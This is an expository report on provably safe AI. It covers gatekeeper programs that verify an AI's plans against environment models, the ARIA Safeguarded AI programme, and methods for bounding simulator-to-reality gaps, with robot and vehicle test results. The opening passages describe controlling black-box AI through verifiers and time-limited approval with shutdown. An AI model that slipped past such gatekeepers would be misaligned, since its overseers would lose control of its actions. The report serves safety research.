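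The AI itself can remain a black box. It might propose a plan for the car, and a much simpler program would calculate whether the car could still stop at μ = 0.5 and reject the plan if not. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, calls such a program a gatekeeper. This answers the common objection that the neural networks in modern AI systems, which have billions of parameters, are far too large to verify. Ammann, another of the 17, largely agrees that the networks are too large, but replies that the proof is about the environment model and does not have to cover the network.

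Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the environment model by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. The lowest level has no explicit model. The next levels are, in ascending order, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a machine-learned model that people can partly test, a model that human experts have fully checked, and a model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. The highest level needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

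They do not expect the model to be certain. One way they suggest to handle the uncertainty is to use many models and give each a probability. Suppose the car always stops on a dry road, fails once in 1,000 stops on a wet road and always fails on ice. If the probabilities of these roads are 90%, 9% and 1%, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. The answer depends on how complete the list of roads is, since a kind of road missing from it contributes nothing to the total.

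Another way is nondeterminism, where the model allows several behaviours without giving them probabilities. A pedestrian may wait or step into the road, and the verifier has to show that the car's plan is safe in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate. This avoids predicting what the pedestrian will do, but it can bring back the over-cautious model in which anyone on the pavement may sprint into the road.

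They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will succeed in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This holds if ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the system takes ten steps per second. After a minute, or 600 steps, the guaranteed probability of success is 94%. After an hour, or 36,000 steps, it is less than 3%.

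The numbers help explain the suggestion that people might approve an AI system only for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. But a new proof from the same model does not reduce the model's error. Sixty one-minute approvals add up to an hour of exposure, so the bound is still below 3%. Shorter periods help if somebody uses them to check or correct the model, for instance by comparing its predictions with sensor data while the system runs.

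### The debate on the environment model

Dickson objected that such proofs will be, at best, about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none about the physical landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

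Ammann accepts that the guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a sound over-approximation is enough for a real safety claim. Dickson also argued that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need such data. The braking proof supports her, since nobody has to measure every patch of the road, but it still needs some facts about the starting state, such as the car's speed and whether there is ice on the road.

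Dickson and Ammann also disagree about viruses. Dickson thought that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann proposes a cautious test that models whether any protein in the virus could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is typical of an over-approximation. She admits that using this test to protect against dangerous viruses is too hard for current technology.

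In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds discussed a proposal that machines which make DNA should have to prove it safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, who had co-written the proposal, replied that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list safe sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. Proving that a machine follows a list is much easier than proving that DNA is harmless, but it shows that the DNA is safe only if the board chose the sequences correctly.

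Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that an environment model only moves the problem. People still have to be convinced that the model is accurate enough, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the problem moves, because the proof of the sum bound shifts the doubt from the outcome to the assumptions. This helps when the assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. A council can measure in an afternoon whether μ is at least 0.5 on a stretch of road, whereas testing every combination of speed, load and surface would take far longer. Shifting the doubt doesn't help with the claim that a chatbot will never mislead anybody, because the model would have to cover what people believe and how they interpret what they read, and assumptions about those are as hard to check as the claim itself.

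A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the idea "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered. The commenter finds it "risible" that over-approximations could be both sound and informative for the systems in question, but would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter calls the charge unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and nobody had promised finished projects by then. A third asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Someone suggests assuming that a message of fewer than N bits cannot harm anyone psychologically, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N.

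Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply partly that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. It is not clear that this follows, because a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs one that is good enough for a single plan to work and can adjust that plan along the way.

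They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that an environment model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Writing assumptions down is useful because other people can then examine them. But it doesn't make them true, and it doesn't reveal the assumptions we don't know we're making.

Ammann's defence is more modest than the word "guaranteed" suggests. She considers the approach best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. These limits narrow the disagreement considerably, but her critics could accept them and still object that the method leaves out many of the AI systems people worry about most.

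### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

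Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects that would have applied guarantees to systems with physical parts. Existing projects of this type, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

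Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves £18 million into tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs, and makes cybersecurity the first application. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical components or try to break them. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. She doesn't say that modelling the physical world had proved too difficult.

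Still, cybersecurity is a good place to start, because software runs on machines built to fit a model. The thesis cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Those results show that guarantees about software can hold outside the laboratory, but not that anyone can guarantee a helicopter's path in a storm.

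The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, it suggests that the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Brian Cantwell Smith proposed almost the same change of wording in 1985.

Ammann expects that as AI agents take over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. Part of the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, therefore funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and show people surprising cases that their model allows.

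## Carrying a guarantee from simulator to reality by bounding the difference

A proof that a car stops in time can assume something about the road, such as a minimum level of grip. It can also assume that real traces never differ from simulated ones by more than a stated amount, δ. Engineers then don't need to know why the two differ, because δ covers the combined effect of causes such as an unmodelled slope, worn tyres and a slow brake valve. If the simulated car stops with more than δ to spare, the real car also stops in time.

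### The transfer principle

Suppose the simulated and real positions of the car are never more than δ metres apart at any moment. The value of "x < 20" at a given moment is 20 − x, so it also differs by at most δ between the two traces. The lowest value over the whole run can't differ by more than that either, because if every simulated value is at least 5.7, every real value is at least 5.7 − δ. The same is true of the other operations that make up a robustness value. Therefore

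real robustness value ≥ simulated robustness value − δ.

With μ = 0.7 and no delay, the simulated car stops after 14.3 m, which leaves a margin of 5.7 m. If δ is 1 m, the real car stops within 15.3 m, so the guarantee transfers. If δ is 6 m, the real car might need up to 20.3 m, and we can't tell from the simulation whether it hits the obstacle. Failures transfer in the same way. If the simulated car needs 21.4 m and δ is 1 m, the real car needs at least 20.4 m, so it also hits the obstacle.

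Engineers use the word conformance for how closely the behaviour of two systems matches. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the principle for any score C that people give to traces and any distance d between traces. It requires constants H and p such that, for every pair of traces y₁ and y₂,

|C(y₁) − C(y₂)| ≤ H × d(y₁, y₂)ᵖ.

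A score of c on one trace then guarantees a score of at least c − Hδᵖ on any trace within distance δ of it. For robustness values in signal temporal logic, H and p are both 1 if the distance d between two traces is the largest difference between them at any moment.

Bounding the average difference between simulator and reality would not be enough for the braking requirement, because an error of 6 m that lasts six seconds of a ten-minute drive averages only 0.06 m. The specification can also magnify errors. For the clause "the gap to the obstacle is more than two seconds times the speed", if the gap and the speed can each be wrong by δ, the gap minus twice the speed can be wrong by 3δ. The bound must also cover every quantity in the specification. Two cars can stay within a few centimetres of each other while one brakes smoothly and the other in jerks, so a bound on the difference in position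 doesn't transfer a claim about how hard the passengers are thrown forward.

### Differences in timing

Small differences in timing can produce large differences in value. Suppose the controller commands full braking 0.05 s after the radar signal in the simulator and 0.07 s after it in reality. For 0.02 s, one trace has full braking and the other has none, although the two behaviours are almost the same.

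The Skorokhod distance allows for such shifts. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use it to compare models of control systems. Imagine one of the traces drawn on a rubber strip that people can stretch and squeeze but not tear or fold, so that events keep their order. A function r describes the stretching by matching each time t on trace x with a time r(t) on trace y. The distance is the smallest value that any choice of r can give to

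max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

The left-hand term is the largest time shift, and the right-hand term is the largest difference in value that remains after the shift. In the brake example, a shift of 0.02 s makes the two commands agree exactly, so the distance is 0.02.

If two traces are close in this sense and one satisfies a specification, the other satisfies a slightly weaker version. The events still happen in the required order, but limits and deadlines loosen. A deadline between two events loosens by twice the timing difference, because one event may come earlier and the other later. If the real controller must brake within 0.1 s of the radar signal, and events shift by at most 0.02 s, engineers must show that the simulated controller brakes within 0.06 s.

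The formula compares seconds with metres or degrees, so someone has to decide how large an error in one is as bad as a given error in the other. For a controller of an aircraft's pitch angle, Deshmukh and colleagues could accept a response 0.5 s slower than intended or an angle wrong by 0.08 radians, so they counted each as a distance of 1. They then compared an idealised controller, which acts continuously, with digital versions that act at intervals. The distance was 0.11 for the version that acts every 0.1 s and 1.51, more than they could accept, for the one that acts every 0.5 s.

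These figures came from a program that searched for inputs that make the two systems behave most differently. Such a search can only show that the largest distance is at least as large as the one it found. In another test, Deshmukh and colleagues compared two versions of an engine model that differed only in a numerical method. After 296 simulations, the program found an input with a distance of 1.04, just above the limit of 1. The transfer principle requires a δ that the distance does not exceed for any input, and testing alone cannot establish that.

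### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Engineers can estimate an upper limit on the difference from data if they accept a probability instead of a certainty. Qin and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose testers make 99 emergency stops on a track, simulate each one at the same speed and on the same surface, and record the largest difference in position between each real stop and its simulation. If the 95th smallest of these 99 differences is 0.8 m, the largest difference on the next stop will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 95%.

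If all 100 stops, including the next one, come independently from the same distribution, the new difference is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The method needs at least 19 pairs to give any limit at the 95% level, and at least 999 at the 99.9% level.

To combine this limit with the simulation results, engineers add the chances of failure. Suppose the simulated car stops with at least 2 m to spare in 99% of stops. The real car then stops with at least 1.2 m to spare in at least 94% of stops, because the simulated margin falls short in at most 1% of cases and the difference exceeds 0.8 m in at most 5%. More simulation runs could reduce only the 1%. To reduce the 5%, engineers need more real stops or a larger allowance than 0.8 m.

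With few pairs, the limit tends to be higher than necessary. In a test on a simple vehicle model with a 95% target, Qin and colleagues obtained a limit of 0.78 from 50 pairs, and it covered 98.7% of new pairs. With 3,000 pairs, the limit was 0.71 and covered 95.2%.

Qin and colleagues prefer comparing pairs of traces to comparing the overall distribution of traces from each system. Two systems with identical distributions satisfy any given specification equally often, even if individual pairs of traces are far apart, for instance because each system has its own random noise. The distance between pairs is needlessly pessimistic then, so that case is not a good reason to reject comparing distributions. A better reason is that some standard measures of the difference between distributions are infinite when the two systems' traces always differ by a tiny constant amount, although almost any guarantee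 would transfer.

The 95% also applies only to inputs from the distribution the testers sampled. If someone might choose the inputs maliciously, the limit has to hold for the worst input. Qin and colleagues handle this by testing a grid of inputs and estimating how fast the difference can change between grid points, which requires much more data.

### Adding the measured gap to the simulator

The methods so far compare whole traces. Another approach is to measure the simulator's error in a single time step, add it to the simulator as a disturbance and test the controller on the enlarged model. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with a four-legged robot and with small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that people can use remotely. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point that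 moves forward at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate.

To measure the error, they sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its position and heading one step later with the model's prediction. A step lasted 0.033 s for the wheeled robots and 0.1 s for the four-legged one. They took the largest difference they observed as the sim-to-real gap. The 3/N rule for clean simulation runs also applies to these measurements. After N independent samples, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of all possible samples would show a difference larger than the largest one observed.

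For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, a single number that combines errors in position and heading. With 95% confidence, this gap covers at least 99.5% of samples. The full set of 2,400 samples agreed with this result. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97% coverage at the same confidence.

Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance, up to the size of the gap, to every step of the unicycle model. They used this model to test controllers that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The wheeled robots faced ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the four-legged robot faced five fixed obstacles. To pass, a controller had to do well enough in 300 random scenarios to give 95% confidence that it would succeed in at least 99% of cases. The researchers tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which weakens that confidence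 because a poor controller had more chances to pass by luck. But they then ran the final controllers in 20,000 scenarios, and the result still held.

The final controllers succeeded in all 40 hardware runs with the wheeled robots and all ten with the four-legged one, without further tuning. These runs alone show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7% for the wheeled robots and about 26% for the four-legged one. The case for a higher success rate depends on the simulation and the measured gap.

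One weak point in that case is that the 99.5% applies to a single step, while a run in the simulator lasts up to 200 steps. Each step has a 0.5% chance of an error larger than 0.198, and over 200 steps those chances add up to 100%, so the measurements don't rule out that every run contains such an error. If the errors were independent, about 37% of 200-step runs would stay within the gap throughout. A single larger error need not cause a crash, but the enlarged model doesn't include it.

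The random disturbance is also milder than the worst disturbance the gap allows. Suppose each step can be wrong by up to 1 cm sideways. Random errors largely cancel out, so after 200 steps the robot is typically about 8 cm off course. A robot with one worn wheel might drift 1 cm to the left at every step and end up 2 m off course. Both robots stay within the measured gap, but the simulation tested only random errors. To cover the worn wheel, engineers would have to let the disturbance take its worst value at every step, as in an over-approximation. Akella and colleagues conclude only that a controller that does well on the enlarged model is likely to do well on hardware.

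Their earlier paper from the same year, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), avoids the accumulation of errors by comparing scores for entire runs. It uses a search method to estimate the lowest average robustness value in the simulator under any test condition, and the largest average difference between real and simulated values. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower limit on the real robot's average. If the simulated car's lowest average margin were 4.3 m and the largest average difference were 1.2 m, the real car's average margin would be at least 3.1 m under every test condition. The result applies to one specification at a time, and some runs may fail even when the average is good.

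### A gap that depends on the state and the command

A single bound on the gap has to cover the worst case. If a simulator is accurate to 0.1 m at low speed and to 2 m at high speed, engineers would have to allow for a 2 m error at every speed. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace the single bound with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which depends on the system's current state x and the command u. If a simple mathematical model predicts the next state f(x, u), the next state in a detailed simulator lies between f(x, u) − γ(x, u) and f(x, u) + γ(x, u).

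To find γ, they run the model and the simulator from a grid of states with every possible command, and record the difference after one step. They then fit a function g that is at least as large as the difference at every grid point. The states between grid points need an extra allowance, so the formula is

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L × s.

Here s is the furthest that any state can be from a grid point. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. It is the sum of two such limits, one for the difference between model and simulator and one for g. For example, suppose engineers know a simulator's error at 10 m/s and at 10.1 m/s, and the error changes by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s of speed. At any speed in between, the error is at most 0.025 m larger than at the nearer of the two speeds.

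Finer grids give tighter limits. In a test on a pendulum, reducing s from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.06. A controller that accounted for the gap kept the simulated pendulum within its permitted range, whereas a controller based on the simple model alone did not. Accounting for the gap also shrank the set of starting states from which the controller could guarantee this.

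Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" for this function. The claim depends on L, which they estimate from finite data. If the difference jumps between two grid points, the estimate may be too low, in which case the guarantee fails. The claim also depends on the simulator being deterministic.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows that the second assumption matters. It returns to an earlier example in which a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The team ran the controller from their earlier paper 1,000 times in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, always from the same starting point. Random variation in the simulator, which the earlier theorem doesn't cover, made the robot collide in 44 of the runs.

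The 2026 method therefore puts a limit on the simulator's average behaviour. For each state and command on the grid, it runs the simulator N times and averages the results. The formula gains another term:

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L × s + t,

where t allows for errors in the averages, and L now sums three rates of change, for the model, the simulator's average and g. The function g also includes an allowance of its own, a, for the same kind of error at the grid points. The method assumes that the variance of the simulator's next state never exceeds some number M. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from its true value, γ then holds for each state variable with a probability of at least

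1 − M/(a²N) − 2M/(t²N).

For the TurtleBot, with N = 1,000, Sangeerth and colleagues report probabilities of 99.16% for each of the two position coordinates and 97.63% for the heading. The three chances of failure add up to 4.05%, so the probability for all three together is at least 95.95%.

The reported confidence is hard to reproduce. For the position coordinates, the paper gives M = 0.007 and a = t = 0.01. With these values, the two subtracted terms are 0.07 and 0.14, so the probability would be 79% and the combined figure about 57%. Setting a = t = 0.05 would give the reported 99.16%, so one of the printed values may be a mistake. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and one command at a time, so it doesn't show that γ holds at every state simultaneously. A controller needs that if the robot passes through hundreds of states in a run.

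The limit is also very loose. It allows an error of about 0.11 in each position coordinate per 0.01 s step, while the robot can move at most 0.01 in that time. A disturbance that always pushed in one direction at that rate would overpower any controller. Sangeerth and colleagues omit the details of the controller design for brevity, so it is unclear how the controller handles errors as large as the limit allows.

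### From the average to a single run

People care about single runs, which a limit on the average barely constrains. A car that stops after 12 m in half of emergencies and after 22 m in the other half has an average stopping distance of 17 m, but it hits the obstacle half of the time.

The 2026 paper guarantees only that the expected trajectory, the average over all possible runs, reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, and it proves nothing about single runs. Even the guarantee about the average doesn't strictly follow from the limit on one step, because when a model is nonlinear, the average of the next states generally differs from the state the model predicts from the current average. For example, if the robot's heading is equally likely to be 30° left or right of straight ahead, its average heading is straight ahead, but on average it moves forward only 87% as far as the model predicts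 for that heading.

The evidence about single runs comes from simulation in Gazebo, where none of 1,000 runs with the new controller ended in a collision, down from 44. By the 3/N rule, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of runs from the tested starting point end in a collision. But the result covers only one starting point in one simulator, and the theorem adds nothing to it. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for individual trajectories to future work.

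Whole-trace methods don't have this problem. In the conformal prediction example, the 0.8 m limit applies to the next individual stop because the testers measured individual stops.

### Does the problem only move?

The most serious objection to the simulation-gap functions is that they don't measure reality. They compare a simple model with Gazebo or with PyBullet, a physics simulator, and assume that these are close to the real robot. For any proper measure of distance,

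difference between model and reality ≤ difference between model and simulator + difference between simulator and reality.

The method bounds only the middle term. If a simple model and a detailed simulator both set the friction coefficient μ to 0.7 on an icy road, they may agree to within 10 cm on where the car stops, although the real car would need about 86 m more. Sangeerth and colleagues state their assumption and plan to use real data. Until someone does, their result helps people who want to design a controller with a simple model and run it in a complicated simulator.

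Akella and colleagues did measure hardware, but their 99.5% figure covers only states and commands drawn in the same way as their samples, with the same robots on the same floor. Their study of walking robots also suggests caution, since its method is meant to detect how the gap between simulator and reality differs across environments. The gap therefore depends on the environment as well as the simulator, so it can't be measured once for all environments.

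A critic could say that this only moves the problem. To trust a simulator, engineers need a limit on its error, and that limit is itself a claim about an open system. If they support that claim with a better simulator, they need a limit on that simulator's error too, and so on. Comparing programs with each other cannot end this regress.

Measurements of the real system can end the regress of checking one simulator against another. A difference of 0.8 m between the simulated stopping distance and the one recorded on a track relies on the instruments, but not on another model of the car. Predicting unmeasured stops from measured ones still requires ordinary induction, as it does for anyone who tests the car without a simulator. The regress objection therefore defeats a chain of simulators, but against measured differences it is only as strong as the general argument that no finite set of observations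 makes a prediction certain.

Bounding the difference between simulator and reality is worthwhile only if measurements of the difference support a stronger generalisation than measurements of the outcome would. The robot experiments are a good example. The error in one step depends on the motors, the wheels and the floor, and presumably hardly at all on where the obstacles are. The same 600 measurements could therefore support simulated tests in 20,000 obstacle layouts. Direct testing would have needed new runs for each layout, and there were too many to set up by hand.

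A difference measured in some conditions may not hold in others. Suppose the simulator leaves out a brake delay of 0.1 s. The error is 0.7 m at 7 m/s and 1.4 m at 14 m/s. A tester who measured only the slower stops would set δ at 0.7 m and accept a simulated stop of 18.9 m from 14 m/s, but the real car would need 20.3 m and hit the obstacle. The tester could prevent this by measuring at the higher speed, or by finding the delay and adding it to the simulator.

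If conditions change in a known proportion of cases, engineers can correct for it. Suppose a limit holds for 95% of stops like those in the sample, and 1% of future stops happen on surfaces that the sample didn't include. Even if the limit fails on all of those, it holds for 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%, of all stops. Engineers have to get the 1% from observing real roads, as they do the frequency of ice in importance sampling.

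## Experiments that compared simulated and real outcomes

Only measurements can set a limit on how much a simulator differs from reality, and several research groups have now run the same tests in both. Such experiments can check three claims people make for simulators: that a failure in the simulator points to a real fault, that a system that outscores its rivals in the simulator is also better in reality, and that the simulator predicts how often a system will fail. The third claim is the most demanding. Suppose three robots succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated attempts, but in 45%, 40% and 35% of real ones. The simulator ranks them correctly but underestimates the best robot's failure rate, which is 10% in simulation and 55% in reality.

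### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

One early direct comparison used a full-size car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 s after the car), how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long the pedestrian stands still (1 to 3 s). Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, drove both the simulated and the real car.

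The specification required the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian to stay above 2.5 m at every moment. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 m ahead of the centre is almost touching the car. A pedestrian at the same distance to the side is still about 1.5 m from the car.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases violated the specification. The team picked seven cases to run on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but were close to failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passing cases (S1 and S2). On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start itself at the right moment, so somebody watched a timer and started it by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

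| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Runs that violated the 2.5 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
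| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, five were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. With so few runs, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the runs are independent, and four runs of the same case are not.

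The same problem affects any estimate of how likely the match would be by chance. If the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, the probability that at least five of the six unsafe runs would be among those eight is below 1%. Three of the seven cases had a violation on the track, including both predicted failures. Counting cases instead of runs, the probability of that match by chance is one in seven.

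In their survey of driving tests, Tang and colleagues mistakenly report that 62.5% of the unsafe scenarios led to real collisions. Five of the eight runs (62.5%) broke the 2.5 m rule, but only one of the eight was a collision.

The worst prediction was for M3. In the simulator, the car never came closer to the pedestrian than 5.85 m, but in one track run it came within 1.94 m, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. In 17 of the 23 runs the real car kept further away than the simulated one, so the simulator usually underestimated the distance, which is the safer error. But a guarantee that relies on a limit δ on the simulator's error needs a δ that covers the worst run, which here means at least 3.91 m. The simulated distances exceeded 2.5 m by at most 3.45 m, so none of the five simulated passes would have guaranteed a pass on the track.

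Some of the difference came from starting the dummy by hand. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four recorded track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timing. The Skorokhod distance, which measures the gap between the car's real and simulated paths at its worst point and counts a metre and a second as equal, was still between 5 and 11. The average difference over the whole drive was only about 1. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from one another, with Skorokhod distances of 1.1 to 3.7. The researchers concluded that their simulator was good enough to produce similar runs, but not yet accurate enough on its own to support guarantees about the real car.

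### Finding real faults

The track recordings showed what went wrong in the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four runs it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Developers would want to know about these faults, and the simulator led the team to five of the six runs. Testing all 1,294 cases on the track, at 10 to 15 minutes each, would have taken more than 200 hours. But the diagnosis used only the track recordings, so it doesn't show that the simulated car failed for the same reasons.

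In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made many more comparisons with a much smaller car. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks on a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m indoor track, and on a digital copy of both. While the car drove, they distorted its camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, or added patterns designed to make the network steer the wrong way. They scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the road.

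In 185 of 321 pairs of tests, or 58%, the score was the same in the simulator and on the real track. When the scores differed, the direction depended on the kind of test. With blur, fog and similar effects, the physical car did worse than the simulated one in 27% of pairs and better in 15%. With the designed patterns, the physical car never did worse. One network failed under 8 of 12 such attacks in the simulator and under none on the real track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that natural variation in real images weakens the attacks.

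The 86 tests that the networks passed in the simulator matter most to a developer who trusts it. The physical car failed 25 of them, or 29%. The team trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, each on images from its own setting, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

In the same study, the cars followed measurably different paths in simulation and in reality, even though the steering commands had nearly the same distribution in both. This is perhaps because real motors respond with a delay that the simulator leaves out. A researcher who compared only the steering commands would have missed the difference and judged the simulator faithful.

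Results also vary with the test conditions and the simulator. Tang and colleagues describe a study in which Reway and colleagues ran an object detector on a proving ground and in two simulators, and found a larger gap between simulated and real results at night and in rain than by day. They also describe a study in which Borg and colleagues searched for failures in two commercial simulators and found different safety violations in each.

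The claim that simulation can find real faults has the best support of the three, because a single fault confirmed on hardware is enough to establish it. How often a simulated failure turns out to be real is much less certain. The rate was five runs in eight for the pedestrian and none in eight for one network under attack.

### Ranking systems

Researchers who compare robots usually want to know which one is better. They test several robots in simulation and in the real world, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

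In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine programs that steer a wheeled robot across a room full of cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room to make a simulated copy, then ran each program 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the simulation. With simulator settings close to those of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt, while their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it touched, whereas the real one stopped.

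The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation for success to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the number of program pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

This is calibration, because the team chose the settings using the same nine programs and the same room. With nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and choosing among 22 combinations adds uncertainty that this interval leaves out. Turning off the sliding is justified because real robots don't slide along walls. The best setting also had no random error in the movements, which is harder to defend because real robots do make such errors. Kadian and colleagues take this result as a sign that their model of the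 errors was wrong.

Newer studies mostly concern robot arms that handle objects on a table, controlled by a program called a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Here too, the correlation between simulated and real results depends heavily on how closely the simulator copies the real scene. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 for a standard set of simulated tasks, meaning policies with higher simulated scores tended to do worse on real robots. When the researchers matched the simulation to the real set-up, the correlation rose to 0.895.

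*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built simulated scenes from short videos of real ones. It compared four policies in six pairs of matching environments and found an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores, with 0.81 in the worst environment. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.81 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten if the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed. Chance is unlikely to explain all six results, although they are not fully independent because the same policies appear in each. On Libero, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well in reality and others poorly.

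The PolaRiS result depended on first giving every policy a little extra training on simulated images from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. The simulator therefore scores a slightly altered version of each policy. Jain and colleagues also found that too much of this training lowers the correlation again.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training. It builds a scene from a single video and uses an AI model to estimate each object's mass and friction. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the mean correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911. The team also tested PolaRiS without the extra training and found a correlation more than 0.59 lower, which fits what PolaRiS's developers had found.

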